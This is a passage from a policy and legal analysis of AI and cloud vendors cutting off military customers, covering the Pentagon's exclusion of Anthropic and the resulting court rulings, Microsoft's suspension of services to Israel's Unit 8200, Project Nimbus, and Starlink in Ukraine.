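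In February 2026, a unit that lost Claude would have had no other frontier language model on the classified network. Stanley's estimate in March suggests that it would have waited more than a month for one, though officials might have waived some approvals in an emergency. The defence official who spoke to Defense One said that Central Command had many AI tools and that its operations would not suffer, but those tools could not have included another language model on the same network. Air Force Times reported that when staff began removing Claude, they went back to querying some large datasets by hand in programs such as Excel. The operation would have continued, but more slowly and with more people.

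Today the same unit could switch within minutes or hours if a second model is already approved, connected to its data and tested on its workflows. If the second model is approved but not connected, the switch might take days or weeks. Losing a model in the middle of an operation could still seriously disrupt a targeting cell for a few hours, so adding suppliers doesn't fully address the Pentagon's fear of such a cutoff.

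The gap in capability has probably shrunk as well. In February, officials considered Claude's rivals "just behind" in specialised government work, and Palantir needed several months to move Maven. A unit cut off then might therefore have worked below its previous standard for three to nine months. Now that those rivals have had months of military use, I expect most units would recover within weeks. A unit that depends on something only one vendor does well, as the NSA may with Mythos, would take longer.

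One way to compare the two dates is to count the days' worth of the model's help that a unit would lose. The figures below are illustrative:

- In February, the unit has no model for 60 days, then loses 30% of the model's value for another 120 days while it rebuilds its workflows. It loses 60 + 0.3 × 120 = 96 days' worth.
- In December, it has no model for six hours, then loses 20% of the value for 30 days. It loses 0.25 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.25 days' worth.

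The loss falls to about a fifteenth. In the earlier deterrence example, a loss of 20 would become 1.3, less than the 2 that the unit gains from misuse. The vendor could then catch and cut off every guilty unit without deterring anyone.

### Whether vendors could refuse together

A military can switch AI suppliers easily only because other vendors will serve it. If every leading vendor refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, a unit that lost access to one model over that refusal would have to use an open-weight model instead.

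OpenAI moved toward shared restrictions across vendors when it asked the Pentagon to offer the terms of its February agreement to all AI companies. If the Pentagon had agreed, every vendor could have had the same restrictions without negotiating with its competitors. But OpenAI made the request after reaching its own deal, when it had little bargaining power left. Its terms also accepted "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused, so offering them to everyone would not have given vendors the kind of common red line Anthropic wanted.

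Each vendor has a strong reason to let the others refuse and then take the contract itself. If four vendors each have an 80% chance of holding firm, the chance that all four do is 41%. If one of them has only a 10% chance, the chance that all four hold firm drops to 5%. xAI was apparently willing to accept the Pentagon's standard before Anthropic's deadline. An official admitted to Axios that the quarrel with Anthropic helped the Pentagon show Anthropic's rivals what to expect in their own talks.

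Taking the contract does expose a vendor to criticism. Sam Altman later said that OpenAI's hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company renegotiated some of the restrictions, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*. Criticism can apparently improve a vendor's terms after it signs, even if it doesn't prevent the deal.

Employees could make a joint refusal by AI companies more likely, because they can put pressure on several companies at once and are hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to today's Maven system. Google withdrew, but Palantir soon took over the work, so the protest mainly changed the supplier. The Washington Examiner reported that in 2026 more than 600 Google employees urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, not to allow classified use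 of the company's models. Google signed an agreement allowing it anyway.

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to an explicit agreement among vendors. In 1983, lawyers whom Washington, D.C., paid to defend poor people jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal. AI vendors could argue that they would be giving up money for a principle, whereas the lawyers wanted higher fees. In 1982 the Court protected a political boycott of white merchants by Black residents of Mississippi, but those residents were customers seeking equal treatment, not competing sellers. The Court has also been unsympathetic to competitors who cite public safety. In 1978 it rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding prevented dangerous construction.

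A court might still side with the vendors, but few general counsels would want to test that. The Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and it answers to the president whose demands the vendors would be refusing. In his June memorandum, President Trump already threatened to take national security contracts away from companies that repeatedly obstruct government use of their models.

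Vendors have safer ways to cooperate. They can lobby Congress together for a law against the files, which antitrust law generally permits. Each can also publish a red line on its own and keep to it, even hoping that the others will follow, as long as they don't agree to do so. Anthropic did this in February, and OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

Even if every vendor refused to help, that would affect only the models they still control. If the unit already has a capable open-weight model on its own servers, it can keep building its files.

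## How the Pentagon and the courts treated the possibility of a cutoff

A military can replace a supplier it distrusts without declaring that supplier dangerous. The Pentagon replaced Claude, but Hegseth also declared Anthropic dangerous, so his department had to put its fears about the company in writing and defend them in two courts. Those documents are the best available evidence of how a military customer thinks about a vendor that might stop its service.

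### Michael's memorandum of 2 March

Emil Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation and dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

Michael described a danger that grew as the contract talks went on, from something "potentially manageable" to an "unacceptable national security threat". The August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes his four reasons for the increase:

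- Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law does.
- It wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
- It used the private talks for public relations and grew more hostile in the press.
- During active military operations, its leadership questioned a use of Claude.

The approval role and the questioned operation bear on whether Anthropic might interfere with a mission, but the complaint about the press does not, because a vendor that argues publicly with its customer gives that customer plenty of warning.

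Michael concluded that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to "an operational veto", and that this alone met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms, so in practice the terms gave it nothing like a veto.

In a sworn declaration on 17 March, Michael went further and called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he dropped this claim in another declaration and discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that Anthropic's real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

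Michael was also an odd choice to assess the risk. The Pentagon's regulations give that job to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael ran research and engineering and was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He told the court that reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for supply chain assessments of AI. Even so, the memorandum is weak evidence of what the Pentagon's security staff believed. The only earlier document the government produced to support the designation was a contractor's background report on Anthropic, dated two days after Hegseth first threatened the company.

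### Whether Anthropic asked to approve operations

Michael based the "approval role" on a meeting of 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line.

Anthropic's public position was different. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. It treated the phone call as an offer to relax the policy. Michael gave his account nearly four months after the meeting, and the court cited no notes or emails supporting it.

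Both sides could be describing the same conversation. Suppose the crew of an air defence battery wants Claude to choose targets by itself for the next ten minutes. If the contract allows exceptions, the crew can call Anthropic and ask for one, an option it wouldn't have under a flat ban. The crew's commander may still see this as giving a software company a say in the middle of an attack.

The commander would be right to dislike this arrangement, and so would Anthropic, whose executive would have to decide within minutes while knowing almost nothing about the attack. Both sides would do better to agree on the exceptions in advance.

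### The question about the Venezuela operation

Officials had told Axios that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about Claude's role in the raid that captured Maduro, and seemed to disapprove. Anthropic denied this. In court, Michael apparently referred to the same episode when he described a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a company that supplies software for military operations.

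The government's records don't show what the executive was worried about. The executive may have doubted that Claude could do the work reliably, thought the raid was illegal, or just been curious. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

Michael wrote in his memorandum that the terms of Anthropic's existing contract with the prime contractor "clearly permitted" the use. This helps Anthropic because it means that, by the Pentagon's own account, the operation crossed no red line and Anthropic had no contractual reason to stop it.

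The appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) described the episode less favourably in its opinion of 25 September, which referred to a dispute over whether Anthropic's prohibitions barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. If the terms were as clear as Michael wrote, there was little to dispute. Even then, a customer can reasonably become nervous when a supplier asks about a permitted use, because the supplier may read the contract differently next time.

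### Conduct that did not fit the fear

Hegseth ordered Anthropic's exclusion "effective immediately" but also required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. A model the military depends on is hard to drop at once, so the Pentagon could allow some delay and still fear sabotage. But suppose sabotage during an operation would do 50 times as much harm as six more months of Claude would do good. Keeping Claude would then make sense only if the chance of sabotage was below 2%. A risk that small might justify an orderly change of supplier, but it is far from "reasonably likely".

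US forces kept using Claude against Iran after the designation. If officials had believed that Anthropic could disable the model, insulting and punishing the company months before they had a replacement would have been reckless.

Michael's email of 4 March is even harder to explain, because he told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract two days after his memorandum called Anthropic a hostile party. He may have thought a signed contract would remove the danger, since the dispute was about terms, but the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If a contract would not have made Anthropic trustworthy, Michael had little reason to want one.

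Judge Lin thought that negotiators were privately working towards a deal while their superiors were preparing to punish Anthropic publicly.

Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it, and news reports around that time said the NSA and NASA were deploying it. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would collaborate with a supposed saboteur. The NSA may have been willing to use Mythos because it could run the model on isolated computers to look for flaws in software. A failure there would waste an analyst's time, whereas a failure in combat could leave troops without a tool they relied on. But if this were the explanation, the government would have had an obvious reason to tell the court.

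### Whether the fear was sincere

The Pentagon's dislike of restrictions it didn't control looks sincere. It asked for "all lawful uses" in the autumn of 2025, months before its quarrel with Anthropic became public, and Hegseth's January memorandum applied the demand to every AI vendor. In June, President Trump told agencies to make sure no company could disable a system their missions depended on. Officials who only wanted to punish Anthropic would not have needed rules that also bound its competitors.

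The fear of deliberate sabotage is much less convincing. According to an undisputed account by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth said nothing at the 24 February meeting about Claude being unsafe or open to tampering. He told Anthropic it could avoid a designation by accepting his terms, so he was using the threat to bargain. Once Anthropic refused, officials needed a legal reason to carry out the threat, and the relevant statutes are about sabotage and similar acts. That is probably why Michael turned a real worry about dependence into a prediction of sabotage in his memorandum.

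Anthropic could not have shut off Claude on the Pentagon's networks, so it had none of the leverage that this ability would give a vendor. The Pentagon still punished it, partly on the grounds that it had this ability.

### How the government can exclude a vendor

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes on 3 March. One of them, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. Congress created it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare. It lets the secretary exclude a risky supplier from contracts and subcontracts for these systems. He must first determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered.

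Section 4713 of title 41, enacted in 2018, gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power over information technology. The agency normally has to let the supplier respond before it acts, but if national security is at urgent risk, it can act first and hear from the supplier afterwards. A supplier can challenge a decision under this section only in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits.

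The power over subcontracts matters most to a vendor that supplies the military through another contractor. If the Pentagon had only ended its direct agreement with Anthropic, Claude would have stayed in Palantir's product. The government's lawyers told Lin that ordinary purchasing powers were not enough for this reason. Lin replied that Michael never mentioned the problem in his memorandum, and that the ordinary rules for barring a contractor also restrict its work as a subcontractor.

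Trump and Hegseth went well beyond both statutes. Hegseth barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which, read literally, would stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to write advertisements. His lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this ban. Trump's order applied to every federal agency, including those with no role in national security.

### How the government can compel a vendor

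By contrast, the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, lets the president require a company to accept orders for national defence and fill them before its other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. A vendor under such an order may therefore no longer be free to cut off the military.

It is much less clear that the Act could remove the red lines. The regulations for these priority orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't supply. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is an established term. The government could reply that Anthropic had already loosened the policy for agencies, so its terms were negotiable. Anthropic would have the stronger argument on the two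 red lines, because it had kept them in every version of its policy for the military.

The government's case would be weaker still if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to refuse less. Anthropic would have to make a new product rather than deliver one it already sold, and it could argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what Claude will write. The Act also gives the president a broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities, which might cover such an order. No court appears to have decided whether either power covers retraining an AI model.

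The Pentagon could keep running its existing copy of Claude without the Act. The Act would have been more useful for obtaining new versions and engineering help, the things Anthropic could withhold on its own, but Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic instead.

Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" to keep it helpful during the transition, but he named no law that would support the threat. The government could have sued if Anthropic had broken a contract still in force, and prosecuted anyone who damaged a military computer system. But refusing to provide extra help is generally not a crime unless the government has ordered it under a law like the Defense Production Act. Executives might give in to such a threat anyway, because a federal investigation is expensive and frightening even when no case follows. The threat's effect on Anthropic is impossible to measure,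 since Amodei had already offered an orderly transition.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used another power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. It is unclear whether this was related to the Pentagon dispute, and calling it retaliation would require better evidence. But a vendor thinking of cutting off a military unit has to consider that the government can take its best products off the market for weeks, under laws that neither of Anthropic's lawsuits addressed.

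### The two rulings

Lin blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She then entered final judgment and vacated the section 3252 designation, according to Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) of the law firm Jones Walker. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation in April and upheld it 2-1 on 25 September.

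| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do, besides sabotage or malicious changes | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
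| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and could respond afterwards |

The courts disagreed partly because the statutes they applied are worded differently. Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at open positions on contract terms. An IT vendor does not become a potential adversary, she wrote, whenever it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The D.C. Circuit applied a statute that does not require an adversary, so a judge could in principle agree with both courts about the definitions.

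The two are much harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Excerpts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) show that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, relied on the sequence of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract in July 2025. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused to agree to "all lawful uses".

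Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same sequence of events. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without any sign of distrust, and the private talks were respectful. The government's records do not mention a supply chain risk until after the dispute had become public, and the government punished the company a day after Amodei's public statement.

The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. Hegseth made his threat two days before the statement, and he told Anthropic to accept a contract term, not to keep quiet, which supports Katsas's view. But Michael complained repeatedly in his memorandum about Anthropic's public comments, and a dispute over one term in military contracts doesn't explain a government-wide ban. The refusal probably led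 the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic, and anger at the company's public stance probably made the other measures so broad.

The courts also applied different tests for whether the government had acted because of Anthropic's speech. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. Katsas looked for proof from Anthropic that its speech had caused the exclusion, and found none.

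### What it means to "manipulate" software

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the word "manipulate" may matter more to other vendors than anything else in the case. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the word means deliberate subversion by deceptive means. The majority accepted the Pentagon's broader definition, under which manipulating something means moving, operating or controlling it, whatever the motive. In excerpts published in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, compared this to turning a doorknob or pressing a gas pedal.

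On the majority's reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design whenever it trains the model to refuse something. If that refusal denies a government user some function, the training also meets the rest of the definition.

Henderson accepted that "manipulate" can have either meaning, but thought the surrounding text settled which one applied. The word comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges usually read a general word in a list as covering things similar to the specific ones. She also noted that Congress had passed the law in response to calls from the intelligence community. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. She did not rule on the First Amendment claim, because she read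 the statute as giving Hegseth no authority to act.

A strong argument for her interpretation is that every software company controls how its product works, so on the majority's reading the words about sabotage and malice would add almost nothing. The majority's interpretation also has some support. The list includes "extract data", which a company can do without bad intentions, for example by collecting crash reports. And if a model stops working, the commander using it is in the same position whether or not the vendor meant well.

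The statute also limits the agency by requiring it to decide that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. But courts are reluctant to overrule such decisions. At the same hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

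Katsas ended his opinion by warning that a constrained model might shut down during an operation and an unconstrained one might invent targets. He left it to the president and the secretary to balance these risks. The court therefore held that the Pentagon was entitled to act on its fear of Anthropic, without deciding that the fear was justified.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. On 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak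 evidence for this prediction, since the court turns down nearly all such petitions, but a split decision on a new question is more likely than most to be reheard. The court appears not to have ruled on the petition by early December, so the section 4713 exclusion remains in force.

### What the rulings mean for a vendor that reserves a right to stop

Suppose a vendor's contract lets it suspend a military unit, after ten days' notice, for breaking the usage policy. Under Lin's ruling, this is an ordinary contract term. The Pentagon can reject it and buy elsewhere, but it can't treat the vendor as a saboteur for proposing it. Openness is the vendor's best protection, because Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts. A vendor that secretly trained a model to fail would lose that protection.

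Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, being open doesn't help a vendor much. A vendor that can suspend a unit controls the operation of the product and might deny its use, and good motives are no defence. The Pentagon would have a stronger case against such a vendor than it had against Anthropic, which could not suspend anyone on the classified networks. OpenAI says that it runs and updates classifiers alongside its military models, so it may be more exposed than Anthropic was. It is safe only while it has the Pentagon's goodwill, which it would probably lose if it ever used the classifiers to cut off a unit.

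The D.C. Circuit also distinguished between a vendor campaigning for limits on military AI, which the First Amendment protects, and insisting on those limits in a contract, which the Pentagon can treat as a security problem.

A clear procedure for raising objections and giving notice would reduce the uncertainty that the court emphasised. It would not remove the risk of exclusion, because the majority's definition covers restrictions whether or not they are predictable.

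Neither court considered a vendor that had stopped a service. Lin counted it in Anthropic's favour that the company had offered to help with a transition and had not interfered with the operation it asked about. A vendor that suspended a unit's service in the middle of a mission could not point to the same conduct, and even a sympathetic judge might be less willing to help it.

Excluding Anthropic may also have weakened the government's ability to deter a cutoff, because Anthropic had never interrupted the Pentagon's service. By Schelling's logic, a threat works only if the target can avoid the punishment by behaving well. A vendor that expects to be blacklisted for its contract terms has less to lose by enforcing them.

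### What retaliation cost Anthropic

Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company told the district court it estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars".

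Some of the damage began at once. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

The courts then prevented much of the predicted loss. The government-wide measures were in force for 27 days before Lin's injunction. If "multiple billions" means $3 billion, spread evenly from 27 February to the end of the year, the loss in those 27 days would be about $260 million. The real figure could be higher, because customers who left may not have come back, or lower, because many were still deciding what to do. Anthropic also had a strong incentive to give the court a large estimate.

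The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is narrower. It keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including those that Palantir and other contractors supply, but contractors can still use Claude in unrelated work. It probably costs Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars a year rather than billions, although nobody has published a figure.

Anthropic can absorb even a $3 billion loss. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter alone, so the loss would be less than a fifth of one quarter's sales. The same exclusion could put a smaller vendor that depends on government work out of business. Other AI companies had to plan without knowing how the courts would rule, and Lin thought the punishment was meant as a message to them.

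## Past cutoffs and threats by suppliers to armed forces

Anthropic never interrupted the Pentagon's service, so evidence about what happens after a cutoff has to come from other technologies. The closest match to the opening example is from 2025, when Microsoft came to believe that an Israeli intelligence unit was breaking the company's rule against mass surveillance and cut off some of the unit's services.

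### What Microsoft knew about Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, comparable to the NSA. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about moving secret intelligence into Azure, the company's cloud service. The unit wanted to store the phone calls of an entire population and didn't have enough servers.

The system started working in 2022, according to *'A million calls an hour'*, which The Guardian published on 6 August 2025 after a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call. It stored millions of calls a day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit usually kept them for about a month, so officers could listen to earlier calls by someone who had only just come to their attention. Sources in the unit said they had used the calls to research bombing targets, and several insisted that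 the system had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis.

Some Microsoft employees apparently knew much more about this than others. Leaked company documents suggest that engineers understood the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. They worked with the unit daily on security for its part of Azure and were told not to mention the unit by name. Some of the Israeli staff had served in the unit and appear to have known what it hoped to do. Microsoft said it had no information about the kind of data the unit stored, and that Nadella joined only the last ten minutes of the meeting. A senior source at the company told The Guardian that Microsoft had instructed Israeli officials not to use its systems to pick targets for lethal strikes. But such an instruction is hard to enforce if the employees who could notice a breach don't report it.

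In February 2025, the news agency AP used internal company data to link Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to its article *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025). In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that its first review had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service or used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. The company warned that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or on the government cloud that other companies ran for Israel.

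Neither limit explains the mistake, because the calls were on Microsoft's own servers. The review more likely went wrong because it relied on what employees chose to reveal. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that senior people at Microsoft later worried that some Israeli staff had not been fully open with headquarters. The company's inquiry looked at whether those employees felt torn between their employer and their army.

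### The evidence for the cutoff

The Guardian's report included specific details that Microsoft could check, such as the type of data and the country where the unit kept it. On 15 August the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants, to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the ministry. That was 50 days after the article and more than three years after the system began.

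Microsoft reviewed its own business records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages, rather than the ministry's files. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. The records showed how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services, which supported "elements" of The Guardian's reporting. CBS News noted that Microsoft did not elaborate on what the evidence showed.

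According to files leaked to the Guardian, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were stored in the Netherlands, which the newspaper equated with about 200 million hours of audio. Some of the data may have belonged to other units. Sources put the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, which at the same rate would hold about 140 million hours, enough for two hours of calls a day for a year from about 190,000 people. An agency would need far less to follow selected suspects.

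But 8,000 terabytes would hold only about 4 million hours of high-definition video, and 500 cameras recording continuously would fill that in under a year. A large storage bill therefore supports an accusation of mass surveillance only if the company also has reason to think the files are phone calls. The Guardian's sources gave Microsoft that reason, and Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

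Microsoft has described its conclusion in both milder and stronger terms. A later statement, which appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*, was stronger than the earlier wording about "elements" and said that some of the ministry's use "violated our terms of service". Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the inquiry in June 2026, returned to the milder wording and said the findings were unchanged. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) noted that the inquiry had still not established exactly what the unit stored or how it used the data.

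Microsoft therefore acted without direct proof, but it chose one of the more moderate responses available. It discussed the suspension with the ministry and gave officials a chance to show that their use had complied with the terms. It also kept most of the relationship in place. Smith said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and the June summary still lists software, professional services, Azure and AI translation among Microsoft's supplies to the ministry.

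### Whether the unit lost anything

The unit had probably moved the calls before Microsoft cut it off. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* cites sources who said the unit transferred the archive out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of The Guardian's article, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. This is technically plausible, since copying 8,000 terabytes over a dedicated link of 100 gigabits per second would take about a week.

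Israeli military officials said that the unit had expected the cutoff and backed up its data, and that the military's operational capabilities had not been damaged (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*). Officials would have said this whether or not it was true, because admitting damage would have embarrassed them and encouraged other suppliers to do the same.

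A court case in the United States suggests that the backup was incomplete. Prosecutors have charged Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, over the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and their evidence includes six recorded calls. A representative of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, wrote in a document for the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the service that held them. The Yeshiva World, a small outlet, reported this in *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, citing the court filings. The defence has asked the judge to halt authentication of the copies.

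If the filing is right, the cutoff affected a different agency from the one Microsoft was investigating, and a criminal case unrelated to bombing targets. The officials may still have been mostly right, because an archive of millions of calls can be nearly complete but lack the few a prosecutor needs.

So the surveillance probably continued after Microsoft ended its own part in it. Microsoft contributed to this by announcing its investigation and taking six weeks over it, which gave the unit time to leave, although the newspaper article alone may have been enough warning. A secret investigation would have given the unit less time, but the ministry would have had no chance to respond before losing the service.

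### What happened to Microsoft afterwards

Israel moved business away from Microsoft, though it did not publicly retaliate the way the Pentagon did against Anthropic. By May 2026, defence computing units had reportedly moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as office software. The ministry still wanted to renew its contract on a smaller scale at the end of the year, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Some of this shift would have happened anyway, because Israel had chosen Amazon and Google for its government cloud in 2021.

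Globes reported that Microsoft's inquiry also covered military units other than Unit 8200 and the conduct of its own Israeli office. The head of that office and several managers in its governance department left, and Microsoft temporarily put the office under its French subsidiary. The company was apparently worried about legal trouble in Europe because some of the servers were there.

In June 2026 Microsoft said it would review national security contracts more carefully before signing them and check periodically whether its policies still fit projects that have changed. It will also look at how it manages employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments, and it has opened a channel for staff to report misuse anonymously. Such a channel might have helped in 2022, when some engineers apparently had a good idea of what the unit was storing.

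None of the changes would let Microsoft look at a customer's data. In a shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice organisation in Seattle, complained that Microsoft's own human rights checks had missed the misuse The Guardian found. Discovering the next case may also depend on a leak, though perhaps Microsoft's headquarters will learn of it before a newspaper does.

Berger saw some good in companies acting as a check on surveillance, because courts and officials tend to defer to security agencies. But he warned that agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if cutoffs become common. He also asked how far a cutoff should extend. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself, and not just to hosting it, it would have to consider whether to let the unit keep using Excel.

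### Israel's contract with Google and Amazon

Israel had prepared for this problem in 2021, when it signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon. Leaked documents reportedly show that the contract forbids the two companies from doing what Microsoft did, even if their policies change or Israel's use violates their terms of service. This account comes from a +972 Magazine article, which Pearls and Irritations reprinted as *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*. Israeli officials had worried that employees or shareholders would press the companies to withdraw, or that activists would sue them in Europe, according to The Wire's reprint, *No restrictions and a secret wink*.

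Google has said publicly that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service, and that the work isn't aimed at sensitive military uses. That could be true even if the leaked documents are genuine, because a customer can agree to follow a supplier's rules while the supplier agrees not to suspend service if the customer breaks them. Google could then only complain and perhaps claim damages.

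Under such a contract, Google and Amazon would have no right to suspend the service, even if mass surveillance were fully proven. If Unit 8200 did move its archive of calls to Amazon, Microsoft's cutoff led the unit to replace a supplier that could withdraw its service with one that had reportedly promised not to.

Google and Amazon also agreed to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators. They still have technical control of the service. As the Israel Democracy Institute put it, "servers may be local, but the kill switch sits abroad". If either company decided that breaking the contract was less bad than continuing the service, it could probably still switch the service off and face the consequences. Neither appears to have tried.

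Israel was also worried about its data. Dawn's *Israel demanded Google, Amazon use secret code to bypass legal obligations* (2025) describes a "winking mechanism" under which the companies reportedly agreed to warn Israel if a foreign authority obtained its data and barred the companies from disclosing it. The warning would be a small payment to Israel, with an amount matching the foreign country's telephone dialling code. Both companies denied evading their legal duties. The arrangement would not keep a service running, but it would give Israel some warning of a foreign government's interest.

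### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, provides through small portable dishes. SpaceX turned it on in Ukraine in February 2022, within days of Russia's invasion. The company donated part of the service, and the United States, Poland and other governments paid for much of the rest. Ukrainian troops soon depended on it to talk to each other and to fly drones.

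SpaceX has far more control over Starlink than an AI vendor has over a model on a classified network. The company knows where each dish is and how much data it uses, because the network needs this information to work. It can switch off one dish or a whole region within minutes. It normally can't see what a soldier is using the connection for, although a dish's location and movement can narrow the possibilities, as when one crosses the Black Sea at night.

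Accounts differ about how SpaceX used this control in the autumn of 2022. In a 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea, which stopped Ukrainian drone boats from attacking the Russian fleet. Musk replied that there had been no coverage there to turn off, and that he had refused an emergency request to turn it on. Isaacson then accepted that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed they had coverage.

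Ukraine's attack failed in both accounts, but the correction matters for judging threats. Isaacson first wrote that Musk withdrew a service in the middle of an operation. Musk says he declined to extend the service, much as Anthropic declined to sign new terms.

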